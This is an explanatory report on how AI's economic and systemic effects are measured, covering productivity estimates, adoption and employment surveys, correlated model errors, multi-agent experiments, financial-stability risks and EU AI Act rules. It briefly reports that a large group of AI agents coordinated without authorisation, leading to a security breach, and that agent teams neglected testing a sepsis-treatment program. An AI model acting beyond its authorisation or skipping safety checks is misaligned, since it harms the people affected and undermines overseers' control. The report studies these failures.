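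The best-known low estimate from this method is in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). Acemoglu takes 19.9% of tasks as exposed and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of them within ten years. He uses a saving of 27% of labour costs, based on early trials with call centre workers and writers, and labour makes up 57% of the cost of the exposed tasks. Multiplying these four figures gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade. Jones and Tonetti cite a reply by Aghion and Bunel, who chose other values and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points *per year*.

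*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) used the same framework but measured the saving in a new experiment. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, alone or with one of 13 models. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute in base pay, which mostly reflects speed, and each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by a further 8%. Merali projected that if this trend continued for five years, workers with AI would be 175% more productive than those without it, and estimated that the US economy would gain about 20% over a decade.

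Merali's estimate of 20% is too high. Merali puts the 175% productivity gain where Acemoglu's formula has a cost saving, and a saving can't exceed 100%. Someone who is 175% more productive needs 36% of the original time, which is a saving of 64%. With 64% in the formula, the gain falls from 20% to 7.2%. Merali also leaves out the adoption step, and restoring Acemoglu's 23% lowers the gain to about 1.7%. The new experiment still more than doubles Acemoglu's figure, but most of the gap between that figure and 20% comes from how Merali did the calculation.

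In the same experiment, the models also did the analytical tasks alone. Those trained with more computing power got higher marks, and the best averaged over 6 out of 7. People working with a model averaged about 4.3 whichever one they used, so with the strongest models they apparently made the work worse. Participants earned a bonus only for marks of 5 or more, which gave them a reason to aim higher. The tasks took about half an hour in an online study, and professionals may take more care with work for their own clients. But an economist who used the models' unaided marks to forecast the quality of people's work would have predicted an improvement that did not occur.

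### When the remaining tasks hold back growth

The simple rule doesn't account for bottlenecks. Growth economists describe them with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily an economy can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. For example, a restaurant with unlimited free cooking still can't serve more dinners than its waiters can carry.

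Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links and ask what would happen if AI made some tasks infinitely productive. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. If AI did all the work that people could do remotely at a computer, perhaps a third of GDP, then GDP would rise by a little under a fifth with σ = 0.3 and more than triple with σ = 0.75.

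These figures leave out what the replaced workers do next, because the calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed. If the freed workers could do the remaining work as productively as the people and machines already doing it, the output of those tasks would rise by half, and the total gain with σ = 0.3 would be about 78% instead of a fifth. Few programmers could become good electricians within a year, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth at first. Over twenty years, the economy could move a long way towards the higher one.

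Merali's estimate also depends on σ. Entering the full productivity gain in the formula is correct if σ is 2, which would mean the economy could easily shift towards whatever AI makes cheap, but Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

Their full model lets automation speed up research, which then speeds up automation. They run it with two sets of values. In the first, machines improve faster than people by about 3.6 percentage points a year, as they have in US business generally. Growth then rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve faster than people by 9.5 points a year, as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always require people, incomes in the model become infinite before 2060, meaning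 that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers may change.

Other economists build models in which further AI progress should lead to rapid growth. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. If there is no upper limit to the computing power a task can require, some work always remains for people, and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, machines can eventually do every task. In scenarios where that happens within five or twenty years, growth is about ten times as fast as usual and wages collapse. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI automation, likewise assumes that more computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, up to essentially all of them.

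The slow and explosive forecasts differ mainly in whether essential tasks remain that only people can do. If some do, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at them. Over the next few decades, the speed of automation matters more. In Jones and Tonetti's slower version, whether the last tasks can ever be automated makes no visible difference for 75 years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which fast enough automation may overcome bottlenecks.

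No benchmark measures whether there will still be tasks that only people can do. A test can show that a model does a particular task, but not that models can do every task. Benchmark builders mostly choose tasks they can state briefly and check automatically, and the last tasks to be automated will probably be ones they left out. Some tasks may also remain for reasons unrelated to ability. Korinek and Suh point out that a society might want human judges and priests however well a machine could do the job.

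The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes a production process, not an AI model. Researchers estimate it from how production responds when one input becomes cheaper or more plentiful. Demirer and colleagues used this approach to estimate a σ of 0.25 between code and human effort, which suggests strong bottlenecks, but their estimate comes from one industry.

Bottlenecks limit what an economy gains from AI without giving it the same protection from harm. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that these weak links may speed up the risks, because damage to one essential part can stop everything that depends on it. A model that excels only at software could add very little to GDP and still help someone attack the financial system.

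### How many firms use AI

National surveys measure AI adoption directly. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses and asks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows 17.3% for November 2025 and 24.6% for early October 2026. Willison (2026) averaged six surveys in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and found a figure of about 41% among firms with at least 250 employees.

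Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. The questionnaire then changed, and that change makes adoption appear to nearly double if the two series are joined. There may be a second break from 19 October 2026, when the survey began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" to comply with an executive order.

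Other surveys produce much higher numbers because they count something else. The Census Bureau's paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026. That figure apparently comes from the customers of Ramp, a company that manages business spending, and they may be keener on new technology than most firms. Gallup's survey of employees, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), found that 53% said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only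 16% used it daily.

The adoption column of the worked example should contain the share of exposed *work* that firms do with AI, which none of these figures measures. A company of 1,000 people counts as an adopter in the Census survey even if only three of them use a chatbot for advertisements. More than half of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Putting 24.6% or 69% into the formula would therefore probably make the total much too high.

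Profits have changed less than adoption. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as before. The effect may still have grown at companies that had already reported one, because a gain of 0.1% and a gain of 10% both count as an effect. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. If they are right about productivity, firms will gain twice as much in three years as Acemoglu estimates for ten.

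### What has happened to jobs

The Census Bureau has also asked firms how AI affected their total employment in the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares two rounds of answers. Last winter, 2.3% of firms reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. Two years earlier, the figures were 2.8%, 2.6% and 94.6%.

Most firms in the survey did not use AI, so the 95.7% figure is less reassuring than it looks. If every firm that reported a change was among the 18% that used AI, about a quarter of AI users saw some effect. The answers may also be unreliable. In the earlier round, about 5.4% of firms reported an effect on employment when only about 5% used AI. The two questions cover different periods, and a firm can lose business to a rival that uses AI, but some respondents were probably guessing. The survey also counts firms rather than jobs, so a bank that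 cuts 5,000 jobs counts the same as a shop that hires one assistant.

Payroll records avoid these problems. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used data on millions of US workers from the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations by exposure to AI and tracked employment in each age group from before ChatGPT's release until July 2025. They compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm to remove the effects of changes that affect the whole firm. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to workers of the same age in the least exposed occupations. Older workers in the most exposed occupations saw no such fall.

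A relative decline of 13% compares employment in exposed occupations with employment in others, and is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If employment went from 100 to 94 in exposed occupations and from 100 to 108 in the others, the relative decline would be 13%, since 94/108 is 0.87. Firms could produce that difference by hiring fewer graduates, without dismissing anyone. Hiring fewer graduates would fit what Anthropic heard in interviews with its business customers.

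The timing is also consistent with other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they excluded technology firms, which makes that explanation less likely. But they did not observe which firms used AI, so the link to AI depends on the exposure scores.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers about their use of AI in 2023 and 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and programmers. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared users with non-users before and after chatbots arrived. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects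 larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

The two studies can both be right. The Danish comparison covers people who had jobs when they were surveyed about chatbots, so it could easily miss a fall in the hiring of graduates. It would also miss any change that affected users and non-users equally. For example, if AI lowered the pay of all translators by 5%, the comparison would show no effect. Even a large fall in employment among young workers may hardly change the figure for a whole occupation. If workers under 26 make up a tenth of an occupation and their number falls by 13%, total employment falls by 1.3%. Denmark also differs from the United States in its labour laws and industry mix, and the Danish records end earlier.

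Both studies describe a labour market before the AI agents of 2026. The American data were unusually recent, only weeks old when the first version of the paper appeared, but employers take time to respond to new models. Suppose a bank skips its graduate intake in September because of a model released in January. No records would show the unfilled jobs as losses. Researchers can detect them only by comparing the bank's young workforce with similar groups over the following months, and they need many such banks to distinguish the effect from ordinary variation, by which time firms are making decisions about newer models.

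### Slow diffusion or an early stage

Modest totals fit the view that AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people often confuse inventing a capability with spreading it, which is limited by how fast people, organisations and institutions change. Factories made large gains from electric motors only after decades, when owners had rebuilt the plants around them instead of just replacing the steam engine with a motor. Adoption may take even longer in hospitals and other places where mistakes can do serious harm. On this view, a jump in benchmark scores should have little immediate effect on GDP.

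The same totals also fit the early stage of fast change. If AI adds 0.1% to output this year and the effect doubles annually, it will be 0.8% after three years and 3.2% after five. For the first few years, nobody could distinguish it from the usual movements of GDP. The Census adoption rate rose by about 40% in eleven months, which is not particularly slow for a technology that many firms have to approve, buy and learn to use. An office can also start using a better model on the day it comes out, whereas factories had to be rebuilt for electric motors.

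Past forecasts give some help in choosing between these views. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and only company leaders overestimated it, slightly. Todd had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one problem on that list, about the equations of fluid flow.

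Forecasters also underestimated how fast people would take up AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. These misses are evidence against the strictest version of the slow-diffusion argument, in which only capabilities advance quickly. Todd chose which forecasts to score and made some of them himself, so the exact ranking of the groups is less reliable than the direction of the errors, which was nearly always the same.

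Todd and most other forecasters were badly wrong about benchmarks, but they expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and none have appeared. Revenue of $100 billion is only about a third of one per cent of annual US output, even if every customer were American, so it could exceed every forecast without being visible in the national accounts. Forecasters who now raise their expectations for the next benchmark have much less reason to raise their GDP forecasts by the same proportion.

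## Simulations and experiments with many users or systems at once

National statistics can reveal a failure shared by many firms only after it happens. To look for such failures in advance, researchers ask many models the same questions, compare many employers' decisions about the same people, or put several agents to work in one simulated office or market. They need these methods because some risks depend on how the errors of different systems relate to each other, which a single model's score doesn't measure.

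### Three lenders

Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 5% of good applicants, so each has a benchmark score of 95%. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three reject the same good applicant is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If they share one model, the probability is 1 in 20. The table shows the results for 8,000 good applicants who each apply to all three lenders.

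| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| People rejected by one lender | 1,083 | 0 |
| People rejected by two | 57 | 0 |
| People rejected by all three | 1 | 400 |

Nearly everyone wrongly rejected in the first market can still get a loan, while nobody wrongly rejected in the second can. A formula that adds up the harm from each error separately would still rate the two markets as equal.

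Even a small overlap in the lenders' errors removes most of the protection. Suppose the lenders use different models, but a flaw in the credit records they all rely on makes them reject the same 2% of good applicants. Each lender still rejects 5% of good applicants in total, and their other errors are independent. About 1 good applicant in 50 is then rejected by all three lenders, which is 160 times the rate for fully independent errors.

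An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows a similar effect among agents. Groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs, depending on how they divided their requests between option A and the alternative. Each agent's prompt contained a number. When every member of a group saw the same number, none of the 24 groups using a model called Sol completed all eight jobs. When the researchers redistributed the same numbers so that members of a group saw different ones, nine of the groups completed all eight. Yet the agents chose A almost equally often in both arrangements, 160 and 158 times out of 216. Agents with identical prompts presumably tended to choose alike, so their group sent too many requests to A or too few.

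### Whether different models make different mistakes

Buying models from different developers may do less than expected to protect lenders' applicants. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

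The more accurate two models were, the more similar their errors were, even when the models came from different developers. If every buyer picks one of the best models, the market may become less diverse as models improve. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also give. This is a reason to check AI judges against human judges, as ImpactBench did.

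Those models are old, but later studies have found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A vote can also score below the best model because most of the voters are weaker, so the 87% is better evidence of shared errors than the vote's lower score.

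In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair of models' answers compressed together, since texts with similar structure compress better together. They then formed groups of five models that differed most by this measure. On ten benchmarks, majority votes by these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The improvement is real but small, and Tieman and Markou think one reason is that current models differ little from one another.

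How much agreement counts as excessive depends on how much one would expect without a common cause. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that estimates of monoculture, meaning unusually strong agreement between models, "can virtually disappear" depending on the analyst's choices. In the lender example, suppose 10% of good applicants have unusual records, perhaps because they recently moved from abroad. Each lender wrongly rejects half of these applicants and no other good ones, so its error rate is still 5%. Even if the lenders judge these applicants independently, all three reject 1 good applicant in 80. That looks like strong correlation compared with the 1 in 8,000 expected if all good applicants were equally likely to be rejected, but there is no excess once the analyst allows for some applicants being harder to judge.

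This explanation doesn't lessen the harm to the rejected newcomer, but it does change the remedy. Giving the lenders better information about newcomers would help much more than replacing their one shared model with three separate ones.

Outputs can also look alike without sharing the same faults. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI assistants seem to make programmers' code more uniform in style, while their overall approaches to a problem remain varied. But in competitions where the entries were more alike, scores dropped more from the public test to the hidden one, which suggests that similar entries shared some faults.

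### One vendor and many employers

According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed formally in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can reduce overall welfare compared with noisier, independent judgements, even when it looks best to each decision-maker.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses real decisions from pymetrics, a company that sells screening software. The data covers 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model then recommended them for the position or did not. The data let the researchers follow the same person across employers, which is rarely possible, though the models were not general-purpose.

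Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If rejections at that rate had been independent across positions, about 3% of people would have been rejected from all four and 0.02% from all ten. This comparison is rough because some positions had higher rejection rates than others, but Bommasani and colleagues also found more people rejected from every position than expected when they used each position's own rate.

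The excess does not prove that the shared software caused it. Some people may be poorly suited to most of the jobs they apply for, and separate recruiters would also reject them repeatedly. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. They point to an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, where repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if each firm decided independently. But that experiment made its invented applicants roughly equally appealing, which removes an important reason why real people are rejected repeatedly, so the contrast is weaker evidence that shared software is to blame than it first appears.

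The researchers could also calculate what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere, because the models always give the same answer to the same data. They ran 495 models on 939 applicants, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. When the simulated applicants chose from a more realistic range of jobs, they needed 25 applications each before fewer than 0.1% failed everywhere, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

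Combining all the positions also hid larger racial differences in some of them. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 that US regulators treat as a warning level. But when the researchers examined positions separately, about 11% of those with enough data had a ratio for Black applicants that was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin.

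Whether shared screening harms applicants also depends on how the market works. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings in two simulations. In one, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked people at random. In the other, 30 firms had one vacancy each and kept making offers until they filled it, so the same number of people found work whichever models the firms used. The people hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms shared one model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose.

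*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses the objection that people excluded by a shared algorithm could reasonably reject the system if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce exclusion instead of moving it to somebody else. When the number of vacancies is fixed, a new algorithm may only change who goes without a job. In lending, an alternative can reduce exclusion, because a lender that wrongly rejects one person does not have to lend to another. In the lending example, 400 good applicants are shut out under a shared algorithm and only 1 when lenders decide independently.

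### Separate agents for separate users

Lenders' and employers' systems can share errors without interacting, but agents increasingly do interact, for example when two people's agents try to book the same appointment. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that serves every user, called a coordinator, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. The study used 77 scenarios across four simulated settings and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. The table gives the results in three of those settings for two Claude models, Opus 5 first and Sonnet 5 second.

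| What the users share | How the researchers scored the group | One coordinator | Separate agents that can talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for research | Share of the best achievable value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Testing time before a software release | Share of the best achievable value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |

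In the fourth setting, groups of people ordered food or booked a trip together, and one person in each group had a special request. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed differently in each setting. In the computing setting, many agents in large teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, agents often had the information but did not use it. When patients' details arrived over several calls, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end in 80% of the urgent cases that Opus 5's team missed. In the group orders, the agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but often paid before the message arrived.

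Opus 5's clinic agents did better when they could not message each other and relied on the calendar and shared notes, succeeding in 81.0% of cases instead of 69.5%. Clearer rules helped much more. Instructions that included a ban on putting off urgent patients raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's. For group orders, blocking payment until the agent had read its messages turned 73% of Opus 5's failed runs into successes, compared with 46% when the runs were simply repeated.

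Because Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios to make users compete for something scarce, the results do not show how often real users' agents interfere with each other. The results also do not show that everyone should share one agent, since a coordinator needs access to all the users' information and its mistakes can affect all of them at once. Separate agents can also make mistakes that affect everyone at once if they all run on the same model.

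### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can also do worse as a team when they work for the same user. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the budget would cover treatment for only 14 people, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

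Teams put more weight on saving money than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to trade views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. Tests of a single agent would not have predicted either result.

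In each team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different agent, and the agents mostly kept to their own parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it missed sepsis cases, or fix it once they knew. The single agent's advantage on the sepsis task averaged 24 points across the models, but shrank to about 4 when Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours.

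They call the cause diffusion of responsibility, as when every bystander at an accident assumes that somebody else has called an ambulance. The explanation is plausible, but the AI model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to the outcome of each run, which may have made the link between behaviour and outcome look stronger than it was. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

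Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. The study covers only Claude models, and the researchers chose programming tasks on which earlier work had already found a gap, so the 59-point figure may not be typical. Agents can also coordinate without anyone wanting them to. Barres and colleagues note that in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents worked together without authorisation, which led to a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face.

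### How similar systems could amplify a financial shock

Financial regulators worry about both shared errors and interaction. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that firms with advanced AI trading strategies could take increasingly similar positions and then act alike under stress. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, warned that common models and data could increase correlations in lending and pricing as well as trading, according to Investment Executive.

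Feedback can make a small shock large. Suppose prices fall by 2%, and every 1% fall makes funds sell enough to push prices down another 0.3%. The total fall is 2/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.9%. If the funds use similar models, more of them may sell at the same time and fewer may be willing to buy. If each 1% fall then causes another 0.8%, the same shock leads to a total fall of 10%. Testing the models one at a time could miss this, because selling may be good advice for a fund that acts alone.

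Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyse such risks mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They start with one agent, whose expected harm is the probability of a harmful action multiplied by its severity and by how far the damage reaches. They then consider many agents built on the same model.

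The main problem is that diversification stops working. A standard formula from finance shows why. If N firms have losses with the same standard deviation s, and every pair of losses has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss is

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If s is $1 million and there is no correlation, 100 firms reduce this to $100,000. With a correlation of 0.2, it is about $456,000, and adding more firms cannot bring it below $447,000. Nagaraj and Lee derive a comparable floor for the worst losses of agents that share a model. Separating the agents' networks can keep a fault from spreading but cannot remove one they all already have.

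They conclude that monitoring cannot lower this floor, and that regulators should limit dependence on any one model in advance. For irreversible harm, part of that conclusion follows from their assumption that no review can stop the harmful action in time. That assumption may fail in some cases, for instance if a bank delays large payments for an hour so that somebody can cancel them. The paper explains how a crisis could happen but does not estimate how likely one is, because its numbers are only illustrative.

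Evidence from real institutions is still limited. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (April 2026) indicates that firms were not yet using generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. But the Bank's Financial Policy Committee expects the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", and has asked for more work on agents in payments and markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is using scenario analysis and simulations to study herding, in which many traders make the same move together.

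The FSB has also grown more concerned, and its chair named frontier AI among the most pressing emerging risks in an August letter, according to InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026). The FSB has since set out 12 sound practices to help financial institutions adopt AI responsibly. A bank could follow good practice and still choose the same model as all its competitors, so regulators also need to know which suppliers firms have in common. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) describes an earlier FSB study of how authorities can monitor dependence on shared suppliers. In Britain, ministers can bring critical suppliers under direct supervision, but a parliamentary committee's chair complained in April that these powers were "sitting unused", according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial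 system* (2026).

### Failures that pass from one component to the next

A failure can also spread through systems that don't share a model. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that auditors should trace how the parts of an AI product affect each other. In their hypothetical example, an employee who has had a stressful day tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Software from another company classifies the case as a mental health crisis. A language model then writes a reply based on a crisis plan, and the case ends in a formal report.

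Every component might have passed its own test. The retrieved messages were relevant, the classifier may be right about most such cases, and the language model followed the plan. If four independent components each work 95% of the time and nothing corrects their errors, the whole chain works about 81% of the time. The real figure could be higher or lower, because one component may correct another's error or make it worse.

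An auditor could send the same message through the product many times, replace one component at a time, and record when the outcome changes. This would be hard to arrange because different companies control the components and usually none of them can see the whole chain. Neumann and Singh also point out that agents may choose their tools while they work, so the chain can differ between requests. They make a good case for tracing cascades, but they do not measure how common or harmful cascades are.

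### How far to trust simulated people and markets

A simulation is more convincing when its result depends less on the simulated parts. The agents in "Worse Together" ran on models that people use, and only their users and workplaces were artificial. The study is therefore good evidence that such agents can overlook messages or wait for each other. It is weaker evidence of how much harm these failures would do, since a real patient would probably call the clinic again.

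Language models that simulate people are less reliable, as the simulated patients in the Oxford medical trial showed. Barres and colleagues consider it an open question whether simulated people are valid substitutes for real ones.

Simulations used to study correlated failure can also create the herding that researchers want to measure. If one model plays a thousand savers, they may all withdraw their money at once because they share that model, when real savers would have reacted differently. Using several models would help only partly, because different models often make the same mistakes.

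Some simulations are useful even without realistic numbers. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses scenarios to identify what could go wrong when agents interact, such as trading agents that follow each other and destabilise an electricity market. It does not measure how often this would happen, but a regulator could use such a scenario to decide what to monitor.

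To trust a simulated market's numbers, researchers would need to test it on past events they had not used to build it. It should produce crashes of about the right size and stay calm when the real market did. Markets full of AI agents have hardly any such history. A central bank could still compare two rules in the same simulation, such as trading with and without automatic pauses, and vary the assumptions widely. If pauses reduced the fall in prices in nearly every version, that would be a reason to consider them, even if nobody could say how large a real fall would be.

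## Laws, codes and developers' reports on systemic risk

Regulators have to decide which AI models to supervise before most of the models' effects have appeared. The EU AI Act bases this decision on computing power, capabilities and reach, and benchmark scores are part of the evidence.

### How the EU selects models

Under Article 51 of the Act, as reproduced by RGPD.com, the EU counts a model as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

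In practice, the first check under the EU AI Act is the amount of computation used in training. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb estimates this total as six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 200 billion parameters and the same data, it would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is above it. A developer can calculate this before training begins, and test questions in the training data can't distort the result. But the calculation doesn't account for the quality of the data or how people will use the model.

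A developer whose model is over the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), it has to show from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk in the EU's sense. Developers usually want high scores, but one contesting the presumption wants a low score, and could get it without cheating by giving the model few tools and brief instructions. GPT-5's win rate on GDPval rose by 5 percentage points when the testers improved its set-up, so the Commission would need to know how hard a developer had tried to get a good score.

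The Commission's own decisions follow a list of criteria. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power, benchmarks and reach. Reach is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The reach criterion comes closest in the law to addressing systemic risk from widespread use, but it is a crude measure because an airline that offers the model to ten million passengers and a single florist each count as one business user.

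### What the Code of Practice asks for

Developers of models in the regulated class must assess and reduce the risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes how. Developers can choose to follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence that they do.

Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer should carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market, and again later under certain conditions. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process. Between full assessments, the developer should run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points it has set in advance, for instance whenever training has used a certain amount of computing power.

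Testing the model is one of five parts of the analysis. Developers also gather information that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident databases and market analyses. They work out how harm could occur, estimate the risk, and keep monitoring after release. For cyber offence, a developer might start from a scenario in which criminals use the model to break into hospital software. A benchmark could measure how often the model finds a security hole. To estimate the risk from that result, the developer would also need to know how quickly hospitals repair such holes and how many patients an attack would affect.

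The Code sets a lower standard for benchmark scores than the Act's recital, under which benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of systemic risk. The Code also directs developers to consider the software around a model and the computing power available when people use it, even though its rules apply to models, not finished products.

### Where economic effects stand

Developers must always assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. These do not include job losses, market concentration or other economic effects.

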